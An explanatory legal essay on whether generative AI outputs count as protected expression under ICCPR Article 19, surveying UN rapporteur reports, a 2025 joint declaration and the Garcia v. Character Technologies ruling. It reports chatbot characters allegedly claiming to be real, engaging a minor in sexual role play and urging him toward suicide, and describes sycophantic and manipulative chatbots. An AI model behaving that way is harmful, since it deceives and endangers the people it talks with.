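# Whether generative AI outputs count as protected expression under ICCPR Article 19

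## What does Article 19 protect, and what is being asked about AI outputs?

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR) is a human rights treaty that the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966 and that came into force in 1976. Its Article 19 protects freedom of opinion and expression. Generative AI systems such as chatbots and image generators produce text, pictures, sound, video and code in response to users' requests. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 19 extends to these outputs and, if it does, whose freedom it protects. The answer matters when a government wants to suppress an output, and it also affects what standard, if any, applies to a company whose model declines to produce one.

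Suppose a user types one sentence asking a chatbot for a satirical poem about the president of the country where she lives, and it produces twenty rhymed lines. Nobody at the company that trained the model has read the poem or knows it exists. A lawyer defending the poem would begin with the user's freedom of expression if she had written it herself, or with the poet's and the magazine's if she had found it in a magazine. Because a chatbot generated it, the lawyer first has to work out whose expression it is, or whether it is anyone's.

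On 9 July 2025, a Turkish court blocked access to some content from Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. According to Reuters' *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025), the authorities said that Grok had insulted President Erdogan, the republic's founder Atatürk and religious values, and they cited laws that punish such insults with up to four years in prison. Yaman Akdeniz, a cyber law expert at Istanbul Bilgi University, said that the case rested on some 50 Grok posts and that the court acted to "protect public order". If a Turkish citizen had written those posts, that person would have been the defendant and could have pleaded free expression. It is much less clear who could make that plea for Grok's posts: xAI, the people who questioned Grok, or the readers who could no longer see the answers.

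Governments can also press developers without going to court. Isabelle Anzabi, a researcher at the Future of Free Speech at Vanderbilt University, gives an Indian example in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression* (2026). In February 2024, Google's Gemini gave an unflattering description of the prime minister's policies. The government accused Google of breaking India's IT rules and issued an advisory requiring companies to get clearance before launching AI models.

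### The three paragraphs of Article 19

Paragraph 1 of Article 19 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) reads in full, "Everyone shall have the right to hold opinions without interference." Paragraph 2 grants freedom of expression, and paragraph 3 lets states restrict it on certain conditions. The treaty binds the states that have joined it. The standard guide to Article 19 is *General comment No. 34* (2011), by the UN Human Rights Committee, the eighteen independent experts who monitor the treaty. A general comment does not bind states as the treaty does, but lawyers give it great weight. *The Right to Freedom of Expression Under International Law* (2022), by the legal charity Media Defence, describes the Committee's views as authoritative.

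The Committee treats freedom of opinion as absolute, even in a state of emergency. A state may not make it a crime to hold an opinion, and the Committee regards any attempt to coerce a person into holding or not holding one as a violation. It adds that freedom to express one's opinion includes freedom not to express it, which matters when a government tries to dictate what a company's model must produce. But a poem on a screen falls outside freedom of opinion, so most of the argument about outputs concerns paragraph 2.

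That paragraph gives everyone a right to freedom of expression, which includes "freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". The freedom applies across borders and covers speech, writing, print, art and "any other media" that a person chooses. Media Defence distinguishes the right to seek and receive information from the right to impart it. Someone who reads the peacock poem exercises the right to receive, whether or not anyone exercised the right to impart by producing it. One of the main points in dispute is whether the reader's right is enough by itself to protect the output.

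The UN Human Rights Committee reads "all kinds" in paragraph 2 broadly, to include political discourse, commentary on public affairs, journalism, teaching, religious discourse and artistic expression. Commercial advertising may also be included, and even deeply offensive expression falls within the paragraph. The Committee lists books, posters, banners, dress and legal submissions as means of expression, along with all electronic and internet-based modes. It also recognises the public's right to receive what the media produce. A satirical poem about a president would count as both political and artistic expression if a person had written it.

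The Committee adopted these words in July 2011, more than a decade before ChatGPT. They cover subject matter and medium but do not address material that no person composed. The Committee came closest to that question in a passage on websites, blogs and search engines, where it said that states may restrict such systems only as far as paragraph 3 permits and that generic bans on particular sites or systems are incompatible with that paragraph. A search engine, however, mostly leads its users to things that people wrote. Anzabi nonetheless argues that the treaty's open wording on media provides a solid basis for protecting AI-generated expression. This is an advocate's reading, and a natural one, but no court has adopted it in a holding.

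Paragraph 3 begins by attaching "special duties and responsibilities" to freedom of expression and then sets the conditions for restricting it. Lawyers call these conditions the three-part test:

- The restriction must be provided by law. In the Committee's reading, the law must be public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it, and it may not give officials unfettered discretion.
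- The restriction must serve an aim that the treaty lists. These are respect for the rights or reputations of others, and the protection of national security, public order, public health or morals. The list is exhaustive.
- The restriction must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it. The state has to choose the least intrusive means that would work, and to show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat".

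The state bears the burden of proof throughout, and the Committee insists that restriction must remain the exception. Article 20 requires states to prohibit war propaganda and incitement to hatred by law, but the Committee holds that even these prohibitions must satisfy Article 19(3).

The Committee places a particularly high value on uninhibited expression about political figures. It holds that insulting a public figure does not alone justify a penalty, and it has voiced concern about laws against lese-majesty and defaming the head of state. A president would therefore start from a weak position in trying to justify a ban on the peacock poem under Article 19(3). But if a court accepted that the poem was nobody's expression and that Article 19 did not apply, the president might not have to justify the ban at all.

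Article 19 binds states. Companies are not parties to the treaty, so a company does not breach it when its chatbot refuses to write the poem. However, the Committee requires states to protect people from private acts that would impair their freedom of expression, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. Companies also have a non-binding responsibility to respect human rights under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

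### How an output comes about

Arguments about whose expression an output is depend largely on who controlled each part of its production. The Council of Europe's *Guidance Note on the Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, which a committee of the European human rights organisation adopted in December 2025, divides that process into layers. First, a developer trains a base model on an enormous body of data, and the model acquires statistical patterns from it. For the poem, the relevant data would include verse and political jokes by thousands of writers who had never heard of the user or her president. The developer then trains the base model further to make it an assistant that follows instructions, aligns its outputs with human preferences, and adds content policies and filters. The final layer is the product the user sees, which may add memory, suggested prompts or a search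 of outside sources.

Some developers publish the rules they train their models to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a ranking of instructions from OpenAI, businesses that build on its models, and users. A few hard rules, mostly prohibitions, take priority over anything a business or user asks. Businesses and users can change lower-ranked defaults. For example, a model should generally agree when a user asks it to roast her, despite a default against abuse. A model would apply a similar ranking to a request to mock a president, and a business running the product could add its own instruction, such as to avoid politics.

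The user's prompt then supplies the subject and the tone, and the model produces the poem piece by piece. At each step it computes a probability for every word or fragment of a word that might come next. The software usually picks one at random, weighted by these probabilities, so the same prompt might produce a different poem about the president the next time.

So neither the developer nor the user chose the peacock. The developer shaped the range of poems the model could produce, and may have decided whether it would mock politicians at all, but it did not choose this subject or these lines. The user chose the subject and could have rejected the draft or asked for a crueller one, but the wording surprised her. The developer also has less influence over the model than a written rulebook suggests. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, because training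 cannot cover every situation and may produce behaviour that the developer did not intend.

The Council of Europe's proposed criteria for deciding whether AI-assisted expression deserves the same protection as human expression include the same facts about control. Decision-makers would ask whether an individual directed the output or the system produced it partly or wholly automatically, and how closely the result reflects the user's original intent. They would also consider the design choices at each layer, the reasons for those choices, and the substance of what a person is conveying. These recommended criteria are unweighted, so they don't settle whether intent or control should prevail in the case of the peacock poem, which closely reflects the user's intent to mock the president although the user had little control over the words.

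### Coverage, rights-holder and restriction

The peacock poem raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether Article 19 covers the output, who holds the right, and whether a particular restriction passes the three-part test.

American constitutional scholars have done most to separate coverage from protection. Tushnet (2017), in *The Coverage/Protection Distinction in the Law of Freedom of Speech*, defines the coverage of the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the US Constitution, as the human activities whose regulation courts evaluate by invoking it. Protection concerns the conditions under which a regulation violates it. The question of coverage therefore comes first and can decide a case outright. Using words is not enough to bring an activity within coverage. Shanor (2018), in *First Amendment Coverage*, points out that the regulation of contracts, commercial fraud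 and perjury has traditionally escaped free-speech review in the United States, although people commit fraud and perjury by speaking. There are therefore precedents for arguing that chatbot output lies outside free expression, and the fact that the output is text is not enough to show otherwise.

Article 19 can cover expression without protecting it from every restriction. In *Ross v. Canada*, a complaint that the UN Human Rights Committee decided in 2000, a teacher had published material hostile to a religious community. Canada had moved him to a non-teaching post to protect children of that faith in the school district, and the Committee accepted the measure as necessary. The Committee cites the case both to show that Article 19 extends to deeply offensive expression and as an example of a permissible restriction. If a chatbot had generated the same material, its hostility would not affect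 whether Article 19 covered it, only whether the state could justify restricting it. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) makes the corresponding point about generative AI, that constitutional coverage for outputs in general would not secure protection for every output.

Who holds the right is a separate question, because a human rights claim needs a claimant. Article 19 gives the right to "everyone", and it is contested whether that word can include a company, let alone a machine. In Bassini's view, if freedom of expression were only a right to speak, the lack of a speaker to whom an output could be attributed might be a "killer argument" against coverage. If it also includes a right to receive information, an output could be covered even if its source had no rights. The answer to who holds the right can therefore affect coverage, but it does not determine whether a restriction is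 lawful. That depends on the law, the aim of the restriction and the evidence that it is necessary in the case at hand.

### The candidate answers

Four answers are in circulation. Applied to the poem, they differ in who could complain if the president had it taken down.

- The poem is the developer's expression. The company selected the data, trained the model and wrote its rules, much as an editor shapes a publication without writing every line. Bassini traces this approach to earlier American arguments that search engines act as editors when they select and rank results. The company would be the one to complain.
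- The poem is the user's expression. She had the idea and used the chatbot as a tool to carry it out. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, takes a narrower position, under which people who share outputs as part of their own speech exercise their right to impart information. On either version the complaint would be hers.
- The poem is no one's expression. Its lines came from a statistical process that can depart from what the programmers put in, and no human being meant them. If only a speaker can claim the right, there is nobody to complain.
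- Article 19 protects the poem for the sake of those who receive it. Aswad holds that the right to seek and receive information of any kind includes outputs. The user could complain as a reader, and so could other people who wanted to see the poem.

Some of these answers are compatible. One can hold that nobody authored the poem but its readers still have a right to it, or that the developer, the user and the readers each have a claim. Aswad recognizes rights for both the people who receive outputs and the people who pass them on.

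No human rights court is known to have chosen among them. In December 2025, the Council of Europe noted that the European Court of Human Rights, which applies the similar free-expression article of the European Convention, had not yet ruled on a generative AI case. The Council also described the degree of protection for AI-assisted expression as "still debated".

Most of the detailed arguments come from the United States. The First Amendment forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech, but it does not name a rights-holder or mention a right to receive information, and it binds only American public authorities. Article 19, by contrast, grants its rights to "everyone" and binds every state that has joined the treaty. American arguments dominate because, according to Bassini, US courts and scholars were already disputing in the 2000s whether search results are speech, while European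 law treated online services as neutral carriers of other people's content, so lawyers there had little reason to raise the question.

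## What have the UN rapporteurs said about AI and content moderation?

The UN's discussion of AI and free expression has developed largely through the work of its special rapporteur on freedom of opinion and expression, an independent expert. Three people have held the post since 2018. David Kaye, an American law professor, wrote that year about AI and about content moderation, the process by which online platforms decide which posts to remove, restrict or promote. Irene Khan, a Bangladeshi lawyer who once led Amnesty International, took over in 2020 and issued a declaration on AI with three regional counterparts in 2025. Leopoldo Maldonado Gutiérrez, a Mexican lawyer, succeeded her in July 2026. The rapporteurs have advised states and companies at length on how to treat people who use AI systems, but they have said much less about whether the systems' outputs are anyone's expression.

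### What a special rapporteur can do

The rapporteur's mandate dates from 1993. Its purpose is to protect and promote freedom of opinion and expression offline and online, according to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Human Rights Council Secretariat Issues Call for Applications*. The UN Human Rights Council, a body of 47 governments that is separate from the Human Rights Committee, appoints the rapporteur and periodically renews the mandate. In resolution 61/14, the UN Human Rights Council (2026) extended the mandate for three years and asked for an annual report on all the rapporteur's activities.

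The rapporteur receives complaints, gathers information about violations, visits countries and advises governments, as the Mexican newspaper Cuarto Poder explains in *Celebran designación de Maldonado en ONU*. A Turkish reader who could no longer see Grok's answers about President Erdogan could therefore complain to the rapporteur, who could write to ask the government to justify the block under Article 19. The letter would not oblige the government to lift the block.

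The rapporteur's thematic reports have the same limit, since they offer an expert's reading of the treaty and recommendations that no government has to accept. The UN Human Rights Council's 2024 draft resolution *Freedom of opinion and expression* welcomed the rapporteur's work, but that does not make the recommendations binding. Campaigners value the reports partly because they go further than governments might. When Khan took office, *Civil society welcomes Irene Khan as new Special Rapporteur*, a joint statement published by the campaign group ARTICLE 19, praised the mandate's reports for setting "increasingly progressive international standards". A government that dislikes a recommendation can object that it never agreed to any such standard. Lawyers can cite a report as an informed interpretation of Article 19, but it ranks below the treaty's text and usually carries less weight than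 the Committee's general comments.

Rapporteurs have also reported to the UN General Assembly, as Kaye did with his report on AI. The Assembly has since cut back on such reports. In 2025 it resolved to make the workload of its Third Committee, which deals with human rights, more manageable. ISHR's *General Assembly reporting cuts to Special Procedures mandates* (2026) analyses the effect on independent experts.

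### Kaye's two reports of 2018

Both reports are still listed on Freedex, the website of Kaye's mandate. Kaye presented the earlier one, A/HRC/38/35, to the Human Rights Council in June 2018. It dealt with platforms such as Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, which were removing large numbers of posts under rules they had written themselves. Users often could not tell what the rules meant or why a platform had removed a post. Governments were also pressing the platforms to remove more.

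Kaye mainly recommended that companies adopt human rights law as the global standard for expression on their platforms, in place of their own commercial interests or each country's laws. This meant applying much of the three-part test. A company would write rules precise enough for users to predict how it would apply them. It would remove a post only where removal was necessary and proportionate, and consider milder steps first. Kaye also wanted companies to explain their decisions in individual cases, so that something like case law would build up, and to accept outside scrutiny, perhaps from an independent social media council. He advised states to restrict content only through an independent judicial authority, and not to make companies monitor or filter everything users upload.

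Kaye's argument was partly practical. A company with users in most of the world's countries cannot build one coherent policy out of all their laws, and it can resist a government's demand for censorship more easily by citing a treaty than by citing its own rule about "community" values. Article 19(3) is difficult to apply to companies, however, because it was written with states in mind. A company has no legislature to provide a restriction "by law", and it is poorly placed to judge what national security requires. Kaye recommended that companies adopt the standard as part of their non-binding responsibility to respect human rights, and did not contend that the treaty bound them directly.

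Kaye addressed AI in A/73/348, his report to the General Assembly later in 2018. He was mostly concerned with systems that ranked news feeds, recommended videos, targeted advertisements and flagged posts for removal. Automated removal worried him because software handles context badly and may delete a joke or a news report that resembles abuse. Personalisation raised a question about freedom of opinion, since people who do not know how a system selects what they read may not notice its influence on what they think. Kaye asked companies to disclose where and how they use AI, assess its effects on human rights, open their systems to outside audit, and have people review complaints about automated decisions. He asked states to make similar assessments when they buy or deploy AI.

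Both reports came out more than four years before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Kaye typically considered cases in which a person had written something and a machine then ranked, recommended or removed it, so it was clear whose expression was at stake. His advice on disclosure, audit and human review applies fairly easily to chatbots because it concerns how a company treats the people its system affects. His content standard is harder to apply. A platform that deletes a user's satirical poem interferes with words she has already written, whereas a chatbot that declines to write the poem leaves her free to write it herself. A lawyer challenging the refusal would have to explain what expression the company had interfered with, perhaps by relying on the user's freedom to seek information.

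### The Joint Declaration of October 2025

The UN rapporteur and counterparts in regional organisations have issued joint declarations on free expression in most years since 1999. On 24 October 2025, Khan, as UN rapporteur, and three regional counterparts adopted the *Joint Declaration on AI, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom*. The counterparts were the media freedom representative of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the free-expression rapporteurs of the Organization of American States and the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights. The four act as experts, so the declaration does not bind the states that belong to these organisations. But it addresses generative AI directly, which Kaye's reports could not do.

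In the last paragraph of the preamble, the signatories affirm that "human rights cannot be claimed by artificial intelligence". If a government took down the poem about the president, the chatbot could not claim that its own rights had been violated. But a newspaper is protected even though its printing press has no rights. Similarly, a developer could accept the signatories' statement and still claim the poem as the company's expression, and a user or reader could accept it and still claim rights of their own.

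The signatories come closest to the question of coverage in their advice on restrictions. They recommend that when states respond to the risks of AI, any restriction on "the right to seek, receive and impart information" should satisfy the three-part test and should not lead to "an illegitimate suppression of political commentary, satire or other legitimate forms of expression". They make no exception for AI as a new technology. The mention of satire suggests they foresaw governments using fears about deepfakes or disinformation to suppress jokes about themselves.

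The signatories want states to prohibit and prosecute AI-generated online violence against women and minorities, under laws grounded in human rights standards. They say nobody should use AI for war propaganda. They also ask technology providers not to use journalists' work in AI-generated summaries without consent, attribution or compensation. These recommendations are compatible with Article 19 covering AI outputs broadly, because a state can justify restricting some of the expression that the article covers.

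The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR officeholders describe generative AI in ways that suggest different answers about whose expression an output is, and they do not choose among them. In their passage on expression, they write that AI can enhance the means by which individuals express themselves, including people from marginalised groups and people with dissenting views. This treats the system as a tool and the user as the speaker. In the passage on access to information, the user is mainly a recipient, for whom generative AI lowers barriers of language and technical knowledge. In the passage on journalism, they regard a newsroom's decision to adopt AI as an editorial decision and ask the organisation to name someone accountable for the results. They treat AI companies as suppliers who should respect the news organisation's editorial autonomy, and nowhere describe a developer's training choices as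 editorial decisions.

The signatories also warn that chatbots can be sycophantic, flattering users and mirroring their beliefs, which they believe undermines a "right to accurate and pluralistic information". Article 19 does not contain that phrase. Paragraph 2 protects information and ideas "of all kinds" and does not require them to be accurate, so a factually inaccurate satirical poem would still have a claim to coverage. A more modest reading of the phrase is that states and companies should make reliable information easier to find. Under the signatories' own advice, a state that wanted to suppress an inaccurate output would still have to satisfy the three-part test.

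Freedom of opinion is a different reason for governments to be concerned with outputs. The signatories consider that AI intrudes unacceptably on the absolute right to form opinions where it "undermines human autonomy or creativity". They mean personalised persuasion that draws on a person's habits and steers what she sees over time without her consent. This extends the Human Rights Committee's concern with coercion to manipulation, in which the person may not notice any pressure.

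This extension could matter a great deal because freedom of opinion, unlike expression, admits no restrictions. Suppose a chatbot spent months nudging a user towards the governing party. The user might have a right to receive its outputs as information, and also a right not to be manipulated through them. The signatories distinguish manipulation from persuasion mainly by the lack of consent, but leave the boundary vague. A user who asks for the best case for a party has consented to hear it, but it is less clear what she has consented to when she asks for a neutral summary and receives a slanted one. A government could also abuse a vague definition of manipulation by describing any criticism that changes minds as an attack on freedom of opinion.

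Drawing on the UN Guiding Principles, the signatories ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence at every stage of an AI system's life. This is a continuing process of finding and addressing the harm their activities may cause. Companies should publish their assessments, pay specific attention to freedom of expression, and submit to independent scrutiny. Their policies should comply with human rights law, and users should be able to find and understand them. States should make due diligence compulsory and set up bodies that test how generative AI affects free expression.

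The UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR officeholders ask companies to explain their use of AI in moderating and curating content and to let people challenge "content governance decisions". They say companies should set a prompt time limit for resolving appeals and provide human oversight where the case turns on context or the measure is severe. Users would remain free to go to court. This procedure fits a platform that removes a post, but the signatories do not mention a model's refusal, and it is debatable whether declining to write a poem counts as a content governance decision. They also recommend more broadly that companies provide remedies for violations of free expression that result from activities at any stage in the life of an AI system. A user could more easily challenge a refusal under that wording, but she would first have to show that the refusal violated her freedom of expression.

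The same four offices (UN, OSCE, OAS and ACHPR) then issued the *Declaración conjunta sobre el derecho a la libertad de expresión* (2026), on children's freedom of expression and access to information in the digital age.

### Khan's last reports

In a 2025 report on elections, Khan criticised social media companies for backsliding on their commitments to safety and electoral integrity, according to Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Freedom of Expression and Elections in the Digital Age*. Her final report, *Freedom of expression in new frontiers* (A/HRC/62/67), which she presented to the Human Rights Council on 17 June 2026, is about the combined power of governments and a few large technology companies over what people can say and learn.

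Part of the report concerns generative AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Special Rapporteur Warns of ‘Crisis of Expression’*, Khan was troubled by AI-powered information services that both generate content and control a platform. Grok is a clear example, since the same corporate group runs the chatbot and the network where its answers circulate. Khan also warned about chatbots that form manipulative relationships with children, tools that produce sexualised material involving minors, and AI search summaries that draw readers and advertising revenue away from news organisations. She nevertheless opposed blanket age-based bans on social media, which she thought might be disproportionate, discriminatory and ineffective. She preferred that governments require companies to design their products for children's safety.

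Khan argued that a small number of "tech oligarchs" now have more influence over the flow of information than traditional media owners ever had. She drew the comparison to argue for accountability. She criticised companies for relaxing content moderation and reducing independent fact-checking without adequate human rights due diligence, and she called for independent regulation, stronger data protection and measures to reduce dependence on dominant platforms. An AI company that regards its model's outputs as its own expression might also welcome the comparison, because it would like the editorial freedom that media owners enjoy.

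Khan was just as wary of governments. At the press conference recorded in OHCHR's *Freedom of Expression in new frontiers*, she said that states often regulate to promote censorship, and that liberal democracies increasingly use criminal law against dissent. She asked for "smart regulation" based on human rights law, with regulators free from political influence. According to CADE's *UN Special Rapporteur addresses state and corporate power* (2026), the report also insists that restrictions on expression be lawful, necessary and proportionate. Her position therefore gives little support to a government that wants to censor a chatbot's unflattering outputs, even though she thinks the company that owns the chatbot is too powerful.

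Khan also returned to freedom of opinion in her opening remarks to the press, describing a public that no longer controls its own opinions and struggles in information environments "polluted by hate". She complained that governments promote AI as a driver of economic growth and play down its risks, while legal frameworks remain "extremely weak". In her speech to the Council, she warned of AI running "amok", according to an AFP report in The News, *Freedom of expression ‘shrinking dangerously’* (2026). Her warnings about influence are strong, but like the Joint Declaration, they leave open how to tell an output that manipulates someone from one that merely persuades them.

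In her final report, Khan held that international human rights law has no gaps and that what is missing is "political will and collective strength". This is a persuasive answer to companies that present AI as beyond the reach of existing law, because the three-part test and the duty of states to protect people from private abuses already exist. It could mislead a reader interested in outputs, though, because law that is adequate for holding companies to account can still leave lawyers disagreeing about how its terms apply to a new case. Neither Media Rights Agenda nor CADE attributes to Khan a view on whether an output is the developer's expression, the user's or no one's, and her opening remarks to the press did not address the question. Her recommendations still bear on it. If outputs were the developer's own expression, a company could object that a duty to assess, explain or alter them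 interferes with its freedom to speak, and a state that followed Khan's advice would need to answer that objection.

### The Council's resolution and the new rapporteur

Three weeks after Khan's presentation, at the end of the same session, the Council adopted a resolution on freedom of opinion and expression. Canada and a core group of other states had proposed it, according to *Freedom of Opinion and Expression*, a statement of support from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The resolution's best-known passage urges governments to stop imprisoning people for media offences. Media Rights Agenda's *Landmark UN Human Rights Council Resolution* reports that it also calls for products and business practices to respect international human rights standards.

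The Council asked the UN human rights office to consult widely and prepare a study of emerging threats to free expression, including those from the misuse of AI. The office is due to present it at the Council's 67th session, which should fall in early 2028 if the Council keeps to three sessions a year. Given that remit, the study will naturally focus on AI as a danger to expression. The office could also use it to consider when AI outputs are themselves expression, but the request, as Media Rights Agenda reports it, does not include this.

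The Council appointed Maldonado on 8 July 2026 for three years. A week later, in an interview with María Cabadas of El Universal, *Cada 19 horas agreden a un periodista en México* (2026), he said that freedom of expression was going through its worst period in half a century. The interview covered the misuse of AI and the manipulation of discussion on social media, but most of his examples were attacks on journalists, which he said happened roughly every 19 hours in Mexico. He said judicial harassment had grown especially fast in 2025.

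Maldonado has since put forward a preliminary framework for his term and invited comments on it through a questionnaire. The answers will inform a "vision-setting report" in 2027 and his priorities for 2026 to 2029, according to an October 2026 submission by the APC, a network of civil society groups that work on internet issues. The Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups, called the framework a sound basis for the mandate's work. According to Samaya Anjum's summary, *GNI Submission on the Strategic Priorities of the UN Special Rapporteur* (2026), the initiative asks Maldonado to look closely at government interventions in AI, because poorly designed measures can undermine privacy, anonymity and access to information even when they serve a legitimate purpose. These interventions include official guidance and public procurement as well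 as legislation, according to CADE's *The Global Network Initiative urges UN Special Rapporteur* (2026). Such an inquiry could examine informal pressure like India's 2024 advisory to AI companies, which followed Gemini's answer about the prime minister.

### What the mandate has settled, and what it has left open

If the president in the earlier example tried to ban the satirical poem, a lawyer opposing the ban could quote the UN rapporteur and three regional counterparts on the need to spare satire when regulating AI. The president's lawyer could no longer credibly argue that the three-part test does not apply because the technology is new. The president could still argue that the poem is nobody's expression, since the signatories do not address that argument.

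Their wording favours the user, who sought the poem and received it, and they would have had little reason to mention satire in advice about AI if they thought machine-made satire fell outside Article 19. But they may have been thinking of satire that people make with AI tools, or of human satire that a badly drafted AI law would restrict by accident, so the text supports a broad reading without establishing it.

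The UN rapporteurs have been firmer about companies' responsibilities than about their rights. Since 2018 they have asked companies to respect users' freedom of expression, explain their decisions and provide remedies. The Joint Declaration does not address whether a developer may claim that its model's outputs and refusals are an exercise of the company's own freedom of expression. In the United States, developers have made versions of that argument in court.

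## What have American courts decided about chatbot output?

As of December 2026, no American court appears to have given a final ruling on whether a chatbot's output is speech under the First Amendment. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered the question at length but declined to answer it, and the parties later settled. The developer in that case relied mainly on its users' right to receive outputs, so it did not have to show that the outputs were its own expression. Other judges have decided cases involving AI companies on other grounds, such as libel law or the breakdown of a government contract.

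### Strict scrutiny and the Spence test

The First Amendment restrains government, but a company can still invoke it against a mother who sues over her son's death, because a court order to pay damages is itself an act of government. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which limited libel suits by public officials, the Supreme Court has recognised that the First Amendment can bar damages for speech.

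Courts are most suspicious of content-based rules, which apply to speech because of its subject or message. A law forbidding chatbots to mock the president would be content-based. Under a test called strict scrutiny, the government must show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and it usually fails. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California lost its ban on selling violent video games to children because it could not prove that the games caused harm. A few narrow categories of speech, such as incitement, true threats and defamation, get little or no protection. Like Article 19's three-part test, strict scrutiny applies only if the court first accepts that the case involves speech.

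Courts sometimes have to decide whether conduct counts as speech, a question that seldom arises for words. In 1970 a student hung an American flag upside down from his window with a peace symbol taped to it. The Supreme Court held in *Spence v. Washington* (1974) that this was protected expression, because the student intended to convey a particular message and viewers were very likely to understand it. These two conditions are known as the Spence test. In 1995 the Court relaxed the requirement of a particular message, remarking that the First Amendment unquestionably protects Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky".

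A chatbot's output fits this scheme badly. It consists of words, and courts do not normally apply the Spence test to words. Readers would easily find a message in the output, but a court applying the test would struggle to identify the person who intended that message.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA, which the company refused to release in 2021 on safety grounds. They left and founded Character Technologies, whose app, Character.AI, lets users chat with characters modelled on celebrities and fictional people. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida describes what happened next as Megan Garcia alleged it, because the judge had to accept her allegations as true at that stage.

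Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, began using the app in April 2023, when he was 14. The app was then rated for ages 12 and over. Its characters imitated typing and stuttering, and many insisted they were real people. Sewell talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, some of whom engaged in sexual role play with him, and he came to believe he was in love with one called Daenerys. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. His parents took away his phone in February 2024, but he found it five days later and told the Daenerys character that he could come home to her right then. The character urged him to do so, and he killed himself moments later.

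Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. Her claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unfair trade practices and intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Courthouse News reported that she wanted damages and further safety measures.

Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss every claim on First Amendment grounds. It compared the case to failed suits in which families blamed a suicide on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" or the game Dungeons and Dragons. It also compared its characters to computer-controlled characters in video games. The company argued that the court did not need to identify a speaker, because the public has a right to receive speech whatever its source. It also argued that the Spence test did not apply because the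 output was "pure speech", meaning words rather than expressive conduct.

Garcia's lawyers replied that output is speech only if a human being intends to communicate a message through it, and that language models "have no intentions in the sense that humans do". *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025) reports that they also cited a 1980s decision about Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human speech and collected money from the public. They sued when Augusta, Georgia, required them to get a business licence, and the appeals court refused to hear any claim about Blackie's own free speech because a cat is not a person. Character Technologies answered that the discussion of Blackie's rights was a humorous footnote that did not address the rights of listeners.

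### Judge Conway's order

Judge Anne Conway ruled on 21 May 2025. She first considered whether the company could rely on its users' rights. People in American courts can usually assert only their own rights, but there is an exception for sellers. In a 1976 case, a beer vendor could challenge a law that stopped her selling to young men but not to young women, although the law discriminated against her customers, not her. Conway thought Character Technologies was in a similar position, because Garcia wanted to restrict what it distributed to its users. She added in a footnote, citing the talking-cat case, that the chatbot itself was not a person with constitutional rights.

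The company still had to show that its users were receiving speech. Conway thought it had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech" and had relied on analogies without developing them. The company likened chatbots to video games, but she wanted to know how they were alike, because the Supreme Court had protected games on the ground that they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and music, and through the player's part in the story.

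Conway agreed with the company that the requirement of an intended message belonged to the test for conduct. But she reasoned that because the test picks out conduct that is enough like speech, speech must be expressive too. To decide whether the output was expressive, she turned to Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation. Barrett had wondered whether a platform that lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful is still making a human choice about expression. Conway thought Character.AI's output was more like that situation than like software carrying out a rule a person had chosen. She concluded that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech".

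It remains unclear what would have persuaded her. She said that speech need not pass the Spence test, but she did not say whether a human must intend the particular words or only something more general, or whether no intent is needed as long as readers find ideas in the result.

Conway also held that the app was a product, so Garcia could sue over its design but not over the "ideas or expressions within the app". On this view, the lack of age checks and reporting tools counts as design. The distinction is harder to apply to Garcia's complaint that the characters used human mannerisms. The company chose to build characters that hesitate, but users see that hesitation as "uhm" in the output's text. A court that treated output as speech would have to decide whether such a feature is design or expression. If it counted as design, part of Garcia's case might survive even a ruling that chatbots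 produce speech.

### What the ruling settled

A court can, without contradiction, let a company assert its users' right to receive speech and decline to say that there is any speech, because allowing an argument does not mean accepting it. The beer vendor could raise her customers' rights before the court had decided whether the law violated them. Conway wrote of the users' "purported" right and put the chatbot's "speech" in quotation marks. *In lawsuit over teen’s death, judge rejects arguments* (Payne, 2025), an Associated Press account, reported that she found users to have a right to receive that speech, which goes further than she did.

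Conway assumed that a right to receive depends on there being speech to receive, but not that the speech must come from a speaker with rights of its own. She quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment is written in terms of speech and "not speakers". The requirement that there be speech may be easier to deal with under Article 19, which grants a freedom to receive "information and ideas" and never requires them to be speech.

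A motion to dismiss tests whether a plaintiff's allegations, if true, could support a claim. Conway therefore had no evidence about how the company trained its model or wrote its characters, and she could have reached a different view after seeing some. She repeatedly limited her statements to that stage of the case, and her order does not bind any other judge. Conway let Garcia pursue most of her claims but dismissed the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to MLex's *Character Technologies, Google must face US claims over teen's suicide* (2025).

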